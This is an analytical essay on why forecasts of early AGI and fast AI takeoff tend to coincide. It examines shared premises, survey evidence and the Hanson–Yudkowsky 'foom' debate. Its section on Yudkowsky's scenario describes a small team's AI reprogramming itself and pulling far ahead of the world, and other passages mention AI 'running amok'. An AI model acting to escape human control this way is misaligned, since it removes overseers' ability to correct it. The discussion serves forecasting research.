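# Why short AI timelines and fast-takeoff forecasts go together: key insights and other shared premises

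## What are the two forecasts, and what would it mean for one belief to lie behind both?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work a skilled human can do. Forecasters disagree mostly about when it will arrive and how quickly AI will go from modestly useful to far beyond human ability. Their answers to these two questions seem to be linked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sorts expert opinion into camps along these lines. Its "scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the early 2030s and think AI-driven research will speed up the progress that follows. Researchers who think present methods still need some new ideas expect AGI in the mid-2030s or the 2040s, and a gradual change. The camps are idealised types and are not based on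 a survey, so they describe which views typically go together but don't measure how often they do.

The two forecasts have no obvious reason to go together. One is about a date and the other is about a duration, and a forecaster could in principle combine any date with any duration.

### Timelines, takeoff and key insights

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A short timeline puts high probability on the next few years, counted from the day of the forecast. For example, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 ever since 2001, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. That was a long timeline in 2001 and is a very short one now.

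A forecast date also means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two milestones that sound similar. Some short timelines are for a narrower milestone, some way before AGI. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

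Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modestly useful to far beyond human ability, or, as the research group AI Impacts puts it, from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". A takeoff is fast if it is over before weaker AI has had time to transform the world, and slow if weaker AI transforms the world first. People measure it with different clocks:

- The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), starts at human-level AI and stops at superintelligence. Minutes to days is fast, months to years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow.
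- The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano looks at the economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even this "slow" takeoff involves growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate.
- Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, starts at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, counted by economic value, and stops at AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's median is about three years, with less than a year more to superintelligence.

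The two measures of takeoff speed can give different results for the same future. If AI goes quickly from human level to superintelligence inside a laboratory before anyone outside can use it, the takeoff is already complete by Bostrom's measure, even though world output has not changed.

Speed is how long a takeoff lasts, and continuity is whether capability climbs smoothly or in jumps. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, includes drawings of all four combinations. A smooth takeoff can still be very fast. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still very steep.

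A key insight is a single discovery about how to build intelligence that accounts for a large share of the capability gained. The debaters call such a discovery, or a very small set of them, a "secret sauce" if general intelligence requires it. Progress is "lumpy" to the degree that it comes from a few large steps rather than many small ones. The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* contrasts the view that intelligence is like a car, a single technology that a team can set out to build, with the view that it is like a city, a name for many separate things that happen to work together. The economist Robin Hanson described the number and lumpiness of key insights as his main disagreement with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their debate began much of this literature.

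Believing that advanced AI depends on a few key insights does not by itself imply a fast takeoff or short timelines. Researchers might find those insights, or might already have found them, while computers are too weak to run the resulting systems cheaply, and capability would then climb only as fast as chips improve. Timelines could also be long, since even one missing insight can take a long time to find.

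### Three ways of arriving at both

Even if a survey found that people with short timelines tend to expect a fast takeoff, different people might hold this pair of views for quite different reasons.

Forecasters may infer one forecast from the other. A commuter who hears that her train will leave twenty minutes late concludes that it will arrive late, and she drops that conclusion if the train turns out to be leaving on time. An AI forecaster can likewise infer a fast takeoff from an early date for AGI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough planning note from a research organisation, describes a world in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, while governments and most industries other than software still make little use of AI. If AGI comes that early, weaker AI has had hardly any time to transform the world, and that alone comes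 close to meeting the definition of a fast takeoff.

Inferring one forecast from the other need not produce this pairing, though. The post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short than if they are long. One consideration in favor of this view is hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that a new insight could put to use at once. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more of this computing power there may be.

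Or both forecasts may follow from another belief, a shared premise. People who hear that a heatwave is coming expect crowded beaches and also expect shops to run out of electric fans, but they don't infer one from the other. Forethought gives an AI example: if each small improvement in intelligence is difficult, expensive or time-consuming to get, AGI will arrive later and takeoff will be slower. Someone who thinks the improvements come easily should expect earlier AGI and a faster takeoff, without inferring the speed from the date.

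The remaining possibility is that both forecasts express a general mood or loyalty to a group. A football supporter may predict that her own club will win its next match and that its local rival will be relegated. Her loyalty explains both predictions, without any theory of football connecting them. Similarly, early AGI and an abrupt takeoff both sound alarming, so an alarmed person may accept both, as may someone whose friends all do. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, raised the suspicion that something like this shapes opinion on AI risk.

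One person can do all of these at once, but it matters which has the most influence on the forecasts. If people infer fast takeoff from an early date, then evidence about the date should move both forecasts. If both forecasts rest on a shared premise, the relevant evidence is about that premise, and someone who changes her mind about the date because of something unrelated, such as a chip shortage, has no reason to change her takeoff forecast. If both forecasts come from mood, their agreement supports neither.

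Four beliefs are serious candidates for a shared premise:

- A few key insights: AGI needs only one or a few further discoveries, which could come soon and could each raise capability a great deal.
- Weak bottlenecks: scarce chips, slow experiments, regulation and sluggish adoption do little to hold AI back, either on the way to AGI or afterwards.
- High returns to intelligence: a given gain in research ability yields a large amount of further AI progress, so that AI which helps with research brings AGI closer and then carries capability quickly past it.
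- Low training requirements: training AGI takes not much more computation than developers already use, which makes the date early and leaves only a short distance between modestly useful AI and AGI.

### The vanishing correlation

If a shared premise explains why the two forecasts go together, the forecasts should be uncorrelated among people who agree about that premise. Statisticians say that the premise "screens off" one forecast from the other. If people instead infer one forecast directly from the other, the correlation should remain even in that group.

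In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half believe that AGI needs only a few more key insights. Of these 500, 60% expect AGI soon and 70% expect a fast takeoff. Of the other 500, 20% expect AGI soon and 20% expect a fast takeoff. Within each half, the two forecasts are independent, so knowing when someone expects AGI doesn't help predict whether they expect a fast takeoff.

| | Expect AGI soon | Of these, expect a fast takeoff | Expect AGI later | Of these, expect a fast takeoff |
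|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the premise (500) | 300 | 210 (70%) | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Do not hold it (500) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 400 | 230 (57.5%) | 600 | 220 (about 37%) |

In the bottom row, 57.5% of those who expect AGI soon also expect a fast takeoff, against about 37% of everyone else. Nobody in this population reasons from one forecast to the other, although a pollster who saw only that row might conclude that they do. The gap of about 21 percentage points arises entirely because people who hold the belief make up three quarters of those who expect AGI soon (300 of 400) and only a third of the rest (200 of 600). Within each of the upper rows, there is no gap.

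Now suppose instead that people infer a fast takeoff from short timelines. Whatever they think about key insights, 57.5% of those who expect AGI soon conclude that takeoff will be fast, compared with 37% of the others. The pollster's bottom row looks the same as before, but the same 21-point gap now appears both among people who hold the premise about key insights and among those who don't. A mood would usually leave a gap in both groups too, because two people who agree about key insights can still differ in how gloomy they are. But if the mood also determines who accepts the premise, people who agree on the premise will mostly share a mood. The gap within each group then shrinks because its members have similar moods, not because the premise explains both forecasts, and the pollster has to look for the mood in answers to unrelated questions.

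The test is less decisive in practice than in theory, partly because it needs a good measure of the premise. Suppose a clumsy survey question puts one person in five, from each half, in the wrong group. Among those recorded as holders, 66% of the people who expect AGI soon expect a fast takeoff, against 53% of the rest. Among those recorded as non-holders, the figures are 41% and 26%. Most of the original gap remains, even though the example was constructed so that the shared premise fully explains it. A second premise the survey didn't ask about would have a similar effect. So a gap that shrinks without closing is still some evidence for a shared premise. The evidence against one is much stronger if the gap doesn't change at all.

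Even if the gap closes, people may not have started from the premise. Someone might become convinced by recent progress that AGI is near, conclude that few insights can be left to find, and then conclude that takeoff will be fast. She has inferred the speed from the date, by way of the premise, and the gap would also close in a population of people like her. To tell her apart from someone who began with the premise, we would have to ask for their reasons or see which belief changed first.

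Holding the shared premise fixed could even make the correlation negative. In the comments under *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Kokotajlo argued that both forecasts depend on how hard AGI is to build, with low difficulty making the date early and the takeoff fast. But he added that for any *given* difficulty, a slower takeoff brings AGI forward, because useful weaker AI starts to speed up research sooner. If forecasters reason as Kokotajlo does, then among those who agree on the difficulty, the ones who expect a slower takeoff should give earlier dates.

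### Across people and within one person

"People who expect AGI soon tend to expect a fast takeoff" describes a correlation across people's opinions, which takes a survey to find. It is easy to confuse this with "if AGI comes soon, takeoff will probably be fast", which is a conditional probability, a claim about the world that one person can make without knowing what anyone else thinks.

One person's forecast can link an early date to a fast takeoff without any correlation between the two across forecasters, and the correlation can exist without that person's forecast containing the link. A forecaster who is certain that AGI needs only a few key insights might give a fast takeoff a 70% chance whether AGI comes in three years or in thirty. Her forecast contains no link between date and speed, even if opinions about them are correlated in the population she belongs to. Conversely, everyone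 in a group might hold the same forecast, in which an early date makes a fast takeoff more likely. A survey of that group would find no correlation, because its members' opinions don't differ.

However, a shared premise can produce both, as the numbers in the table illustrate. Suppose they are the probabilities of one person who is 50% confident that AGI needs only a few more insights. She initially gives a fast takeoff a 45% probability. If AGI then arrives early, that is evidence for the premise, so her confidence in it should rise to 75% and her probability of a fast takeoff to 57.5%. If the early date passes without AGI, her probability of a fast takeoff falls to about 37%. Her uncertainty about the premise links the two forecasts in her own beliefs, just as disagreement about it links them across a population.

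AI Futures Project has published a real example of the conditional kind. Its forecasters run their model many times with different guesses for the unknown quantities. One output is whether better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, is enough on its own to keep AI research accelerating once AI has automated it. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, 17% of all runs show a very strong acceleration, in which each doubling of the research speed-up takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Among the runs in which AI reaches superhuman coding ability in 2027, 35% do. So within a single forecast, an early date roughly doubles the chance of very strong acceleration. Part of this link exists because some of the unknown quantities strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. The modellers put in the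 rest by hand, by assuming that fast improvement in coding goes with fast improvement in research taste, so the 35% is better read as a statement of what they believe than as independent evidence for it.

Not everyone who forecasts both early AGI and a fast takeoff believes that takeoff is more likely to be fast if AGI comes early. Kokotajlo, who makes both forecasts, wrote in comments under *Against a General Factor of Doom* that he was not sure the link was right. Part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast because so much computing power will have accumulated by then. In a survey, his answers would add to the correlation across people, even though he doubts the conditional claim it seems to express. Christiano may be the opposite case. He is a leading proponent of slow takeoff, but Kokotajlo recalls in the same comments that Christiano said AGI by 2030 would probably mean a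 "crazy fast takeoff". This is a second-hand memory of a conversation, but the position would be consistent, since a person can think slow takeoff is more likely overall and still expect a fast one if AGI arrives early.

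## Do people who expect AI soon also expect a fast takeoff?

The evidence that people hold the two forecasts together is mostly anecdotal. Jeffrey Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom*, written for AI Impacts, lists nine questions that bear on whether AI will end in catastrophe. The first two are when someone will develop AGI and how hard (roughly, how fast) the takeoff will be. Four are about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend: how fragile good values are, how hard it is to teach an AI a value system, how hard it is to build an AGI that accepts correction, and whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones. The other three are how likely human extinction is if nobody solves alignment, how hard it would be to design good rules for AI research, and how hard it would be to enforce them.

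Heninger's "vague impression" was that many people's answers to these questions correlate. He said plainly that he had no good evidence for it.

### A general factor of doom

Heninger suspected that any such correlation might come from a "general factor of doom", where people first decide how doomed the world is and then base their answers to specific questions on that. He thought they should instead answer each question separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the chance of catastrophe.

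Heninger got the idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to prevent it were more opposed to geoengineering, such as deliberately cooling the planet, though one might expect them to be keener on a backup plan. Heninger guessed that they were expressing the same gloom about every topic. One commenter offered the simpler explanation that people who favour cutting emissions may see geoengineering as a competitor to their preferred policy.

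Heninger compared the general factor to two known biases. The halo effect is the tendency to think that a person or brand with one good quality must have others. Mood affiliation is the tendency to judge an argument by the mood it creates around an issue instead of by its content. The general factor felt less emotional to him than these, since people back their forecasts with detailed arguments. But he was suspicious because so few of the possible futures get any attention. Nine questions with two answers each allow 512 combinations, and in a footnote he suggested picking one at random and trying to write a plausible future around it.

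He also looked at some data. AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, and Heninger checked three pairs of their answers. Two of the pairs are almost exactly the comparison at issue here:

- the year by which a respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance, against the probability that technology would be progressing ten times faster two years after it arrived
- the probability of human-level AI within 20 years, against the probability of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of it

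The third pair was the chance of human-level AI within ten years and the chance of human extinction from losing control of it. None of the three pairs looked correlated to him.

This is weak evidence against the pairing. Heninger seems to have judged by eye, and he reported no correlation coefficient. The 21-point gap in the earlier example of 1,000 people is a correlation of only about 0.2, which is hard to see on a scatter plot, so he could easily have missed a link of that size. He also thought the survey was probably irrelevant to his hypothesis, which was about AI safety researchers. He couldn't tell whether the machine-learning researchers were using several detailed models of the future or didn't have even a simple one.

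### Should the answers correlate anyway?

Some people who replied accepted the correlation but denied that it was suspicious. Kokotajlo, commenting under *Against a General Factor of Doom*, wrote that timelines, takeoff speeds and the probability of doom "really should be heavily correlated", partly because the difficulty of building AGI affects both when it arrives and how fast takeoff is. He was surprised that people's views weren't more correlated.

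Richard Korzekwa, a co-author of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, suggested that many of the gloomy answers could come from one belief, that AGI is an "attractor state" which current lines of research will fall into by default and with little warning. If that is right, AGI could come soon and takeoff could be abrupt. Aligning the first AGI would also be hard, and governments would have little time to coordinate.

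But Korzekwa pointed out that the same people often hold other gloomy beliefs that the attractor state doesn't explain. They may think that warning shots (early, limited disasters) won't change anyone's behaviour at all, that someone will pour resources into AGI despite serious efforts to stop them, or that narrow AI has no strategic importance. Korzekwa thought some of these beliefs might come from thinking that anything is hard to align, including institutions and civilisations, but found the overall case for strong correlations "iffy". Kokotajlo agreed that these extra beliefs should be only mildly correlated with timelines and takeoff speeds, and suggested measuring the correlations. Strong correlations would point to a general factor of doom.

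The alignment researcher Leo Gao said that his answers correlate because they come from one underlying model, and that many of the nine questions are different ways of asking about that model. He leaned towards short timelines and mostly assumed a fast takeoff. However, he didn't expect it to be hard to teach an AGI a value system, and he thought designing good governance would be relatively easy, leaving aside enforcement. Someone answering purely out of pessimism would probably have called both hard. This is only one person's account of his reasoning, but it shows that someone can hold both forecasts without being pessimistic on every other question.

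### What later surveys and interviews add

Measuring the correlation requires matching each person's date for AGI with their view of takeoff, and published results rarely do this. In 2023, AI Impacts repeated its survey, which asks about both dates and the speed of progress. Sarma and colleagues highlight that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Separate medians for the two questions don't reveal whether the respondents who gave early dates also expect fast progress afterwards.

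Surveys of two online communities point away from the usual pairing of short timelines with fast takeoff, since the group that expected AGI earlier also expected a longer wait between AGI and the "singularity", loosely defined as explosive growth or a point beyond which prediction fails. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* reports that users of the Effective Altruism Forum gave a median of 2035 for AGI and about 2038 for the singularity, a gap of three or four years. Users of LessWrong, a forum where much of the takeoff debate has taken place, gave 2030 and 2040, a gap of ten years. I wouldn't conclude much from two groups of volunteers with vague definitions, and gaps between medians can mislead. For example, the Effective Altruism Forum users also predicted when the world would "get crazy", and the median date was about a year after the median for AGI, but the gap was about three years when the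 pollster matched each person's answers.

Expert panels haven't settled the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three rounds, on AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact. One question asked which of several scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. A correction discussed under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) makes clear that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say the "rapid" scenario was closest, which is not the same as giving that scenario a 23% probability. The question also doesn't measure takeoff speed, since a forecaster could choose "rapid" for 2030 because she expects AGI early, because she expects a fast takeoff, or both.

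Other researchers have asked what would follow if AI reached some milestone. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. It gave hypothetical results to 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and asked them to predict how much AI progress would then accelerate and how society would change. Because these forecasts are conditional, they don't show whether people who expect AI sooner also expect a faster takeoff. The planning note from Forethought also contains a conditional forecast, that takeoff would be slower if AI fully automates AI research in 2045 than if it does so by 2027.

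### Do views on missing insights go with either forecast?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and got 111 replies. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement averaged 3.57 among safety researchers (only about ten people), 2.40 among academics and 2.29 among people in industry. Many answers clustered into two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Either a general factor of doom or a coherent model could produce such clusters.

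Field's survey did not ask about takeoff, and its "timelines" are when respondents *want* AGI, not when they expect it. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want it sooner, which could be misread as showing that people who expect AGI soon are more optimistic.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, in August and September 2025. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements towards AI that automates AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome, and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

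Across these groups, expecting few missing insights went with taking a fast takeoff seriously. But the company researchers generally expected small steps, which fits poorly with the idea that they expect a fast takeoff because they are waiting for one big discovery. Views also varied within the groups. One company researcher thought AI's effect on research would be "much more gradual" than talk of an explosion suggests, while a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Most interviewees treated an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automated AI research, but disagreed about when it would happen and how quickly.

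Of these studies, only *Big Picture AI Safety* clearly covered the date of human-level AI, the speed of the transition, and the number of breakthroughs still needed on the scale of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. It is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Four thought a "hard takeoff", lasting months, days or even hours, was likely, and one thought it unlikely.

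The write-up doesn't show how each person's answers fit together. Only five people gave clear opinions on hard takeoff, and the interviewer inferred some of the breakthrough counts from "the vibe of the conversation", so a table of the answers would prove little. David Krueger, a participant who later co-wrote the 25-person study, thought human-level AI would probably need many components that nobody had invented yet, but also found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in less than a month. So a person can expect a very fast takeoff without thinking that only one or two pieces are missing.

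*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) also provides some evidence on whether people have reasons for their views or just a mood. The study used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from Lex Fridman podcast interviews. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

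This seems to fit Gao's underlying model better than a general factor of doom, but the method can't really distinguish them. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated, and the language models filled it in assuming the speaker meant to be coherent. That assumption could make an opinion based on mood look well reasoned. The analysis also sorts premises into types such as forecasts and values, but does not match each speaker's date for AGI with the takeoff speed they expect.

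### How selection, deference and definitions could mislead a pollster

Even a large, well-designed survey of AI safety researchers, which Heninger wanted, could mislead, because people choose whether to enter the field. That choice can create a correlation between expecting AGI soon and expecting a fast takeoff, even if there is none in the wider population. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, half expect AGI soon and half expect a fast takeoff, with no relation between the two, so 250 people hold each combination of views. If 40% of those who expect both join the field, and 10% of everyone else, the field will contain 100 people who expect both and 25 with each of the other combinations. Within the field, 80% of those who expect AGI soon will also expect a fast takeoff, against 50% of the rest.

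Selection can also produce the opposite result. If either belief alone is alarming enough to make someone join, the field will contain everyone except the 250 people who expect neither. Half of the members who expect AGI soon will expect a fast takeoff, compared with all of those who expect AGI later.

Some selection of this kind does seem to happen. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the leading AI companies, and one PhD student said that academics who raise an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Studies also introduce selection through who takes part. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was available for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and losing people with strong views at one end of the debate would tend to hide a correlation. But selection doesn't make everyone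 agree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

A separate problem is that respondents may be deferring to other people. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked it out for themselves, and that everyone's knowledge might trace back to the same ten or so people. If so, a survey of 1,000 people could contain only about ten independent opinions. With 1,000 independent answers, a correlation of about 0.06 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but with ten it has to be about 0.63. Someone who takes her timeline from Kokotajlo may well take her takeoff forecast from him too, without knowing why he connects them. Her answers would add to the correlation even if her own opinion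 about key insights had no influence on them.

People can seem to disagree about takeoff when they only disagree about what counts as AGI. Two forecasters might both expect superintelligence in 2040 and agree about every step on the way, but one has a low bar for AGI and thinks AI will pass it in 2030, while the other has a higher bar and says 2036. The first appears to combine a short timeline with a ten-year takeoff, and the second a longer timeline with a four-year takeoff. With enough pairs like this, a survey could find that early AGI dates go with slow takeoffs, or miss a real correlation between early dates and fast takeoffs.

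The choice between Bostrom's and Christiano's measures of takeoff matters just as much. Some of the people Sarma and colleagues call "economic skeptics" expect rapid technical progress but think regulation, costs and public resistance will delay its effects on the economy. Surveys of the same people might therefore find a correlation between short timelines and fast takeoff with one measure but not the other.

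## How did the number of key insights divide Hanson and Yudkowsky?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and again in 2011 in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists largely of those posts and the debate transcript. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so quickly that it soon outclasses everyone else.

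According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. But they disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI (software that people write, as opposed to a digital copy of a human brain) would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

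Hanson accepted that AI could make the whole world economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one small team could outgrow everyone else combined. This is a narrower question than whether takeoff will be fast, since the whole economy could speed up without any single team pulling ahead of the rest.

### A brain in a box in a basement

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team finds a few new deep insights, combines them with other researchers' published work, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI absorbs human knowledge from the Internet, improves its own design and pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson described this as taking about a week. Yudkowsky replied that it might take years to get the AI to the critical point, and that even a two-year foom would be fast enough for his argument.

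The scenario depends on a distinction between architecture, the general design by which a mind learns and reasons, and content, the particular facts, skills and routines it has picked up. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights.

In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were still missing, each the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He based this on how much an encyclopedia of cognitive science left unexplained, and he was sure the number was more than one and fewer than a thousand. Later in the same debate he said "you just need one or two". The two figures may be consistent, because ten was his guess at what the whole field had yet to discover, while "one or two" was his answer when Hanson said that an AI would need a lot of architectural advantages to beat the rest of the world.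 He also imagined a secretive team holding five insights while other people published the remaining ten.

Yudkowsky admitted that this was one of his more intuitive arguments. His most concrete support came from the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, with some 30,000 genes for the entire body. He inferred that the brain's basic design must be fairly small, and thought it simpler than the Windows Vista operating system. The genome's size is a reasonable limit on how much design a newborn brain contains, but not on how much the brain then has to learn or how long researchers will take to find an equivalent design. He also argued from the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which became central to his later debate with Christiano.

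An audience member at Jane Street asked why the number of insights should affect whether one team gets ahead. The questioner suggested that many small improvements take longer to accumulate, and Hanson added that they leak to competitors. If two teams each have thirty insights that the other lacks, neither has much of a lead, whereas if only one insight matters, at some point one team probably has it and the others don't.

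For example, suppose all insights are equally valuable and each team has an even chance of having found any given one. If there is only one to find, then half the time one of two rival teams will have it and the other will have nothing. If there are a thousand, about two thirds of teams will have found between 484 and 516, so no team will be far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought AI teams would share little in any case. The projects he knew of mostly wrote their own code and could hardly have used each other's cognitive content. Hanson replied that industries can't ignore standards the way researchers building demonstrations can, and that commercial secrets leak as employees change jobs.

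### Hanson's case for content

Hanson thought a mind was powerful mainly because it contained many useful things. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a new city in the desert with better-placed roads and subways, but few people would move there, because New York's appeal comes from the huge number of people already doing specific things in it. Similarly, he expected an AI with an elegant design and little knowledge to stay far behind the rest of the world.

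Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would in turn help them build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds of the people developing them, whereas an AI could rewrite itself.

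Hanson made one exception, for whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. He thought this was the most likely route to machine intelligence. An emulation is useless until the model is right, at which point it works as well as a person. If computing is already cheap when someone gets the model right, the first team can run many copies very fast and might gain a dangerous lead. Hanson considered this order of events fairly unlikely. But for emulation, which has a sharp threshold, he drew much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky. They disagreed much more about whether AI software has such thresholds than about what would follow if it did.

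Hanson kept returning to this point. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, when a broadly capable system probably needs thousands of good modules. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the opposing view, in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI architecture and applies it to its own system.

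*Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes a later comment in which Hanson called the "lumpiness and number of key insights" his key dispute with Yudkowsky. Hanson granted that if one or two insights could produce an AGI far more capable than earlier systems, and nobody anticipated this, a small team might build it and stay ahead long enough to make a big difference. If everyone instead knew that one last insight would be decisive, large organisations would race to find it. Hanson rejected the idea that progress would come down to finding one last simple, general tool, but agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

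### The evidence that innovation comes in small pieces

Hanson's main evidence came from economics. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), a summary written days after the live debate, he said that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Broadly useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Since "intelligence" covers nearly every mental task, an insight that improved all of it at once would be extraordinarily broad.

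Hanson gave an example in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview. A graph of the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 isn't perfectly smooth, but its biggest jumps are a small part of the total improvement. He explained this by saying that most of the value in any toolkit is in specialised tools. If a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will improve a specialised tool and add only a little to the total.

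Yudkowsky accepted that progress might look like this after an AI's first rounds of self-improvement, but he expected very large insights at the beginning. He pointed to science as a "core trick" that worked in both chemistry and biology and let people build specialised skills much faster than before. Hanson thought people had probably tried something like science many times, and that it took off only when enough of them were communicating.

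The record of past innovation is a good reason to start out sceptical of any claim that one discovery will transform a field, but it can't show that intelligence is a typical case. Hanson himself has named nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as cases where a big innovation supplied much of the value.

His second source of evidence was citations. If a few big discoveries dominate a field, they should collect an unusually large share of its citations. But the spread of citations looks almost the same in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson told AI Impacts that even mathematics fits this pattern, although people associate it with a few elegant, powerful results. He expected machine learning to fit too.

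The mathematics example can also be used against Hanson, because it may show that citations are bad at detecting lumpiness rather than that mathematics is no lumpier than other subjects. Researchers might cite the top paper in every field about equally often, relative to the field's average, whether it was a revolution or a modest improvement. Hanson raised this possibility in 2018 and thought it unlikely, but the citation data can't rule it out without an independent measure of how big the discoveries were.

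His third example was Cyc, a database of facts about the world that programmers enter by hand. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that could modify itself. Eurisko improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough, and Hanson agreed. Cyc was supposed to supply that missing knowledge until the system could read and learn for itself.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc had hardly any real knowledge. He suggested replacing its English words with meaningless labels and seeing what it could still do. By 2011 he called its lack of progress a small piece of evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson conceded in *Debating Yudkowsky* that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content, or the wrong kind or format. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, but its failure is evidence mainly against entering knowledge by hand,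 and less against the idea that a capable mind needs a lot of knowledge.

A newer example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw a fairly simple architecture playing better without centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that one large advance shouldn't much change estimates of how often large advances happen, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often big ones happen. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. Go also has fixed rules and lets a program create unlimited practice games, so success there is weak evidence about subjects where knowledge has to come from the world.

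### When did they expect AGI?

Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the number of key insights led them to disagree about takeoff, but it didn't produce a similar disagreement about dates. In 2008 their estimates of the chance of a sudden takeoff differed by more than a factor of ten, while both said machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They may have agreed a little less than this suggests, because Hanson was counting brain emulations, which he thought somewhat more likely than hand-coded AI to come first.

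Yudkowsky believed that few insights were missing, but he didn't conclude that AGI was near. In a 2013 paper reprinted in the debate book, he wrote that neither he nor his readers knew which decade it would come in. He had argued at Jane Street that people know how hard it would be to build a star because they understand what the job involves. Nobody understood how to build a mind, so the problem felt hard, but he thought no one could tell how hard it would be once it stopped being confusing. Without knowing that, no one can turn "about ten insights" into a date. He also said that his argument only needed technology to keep advancing, not to accelerate.

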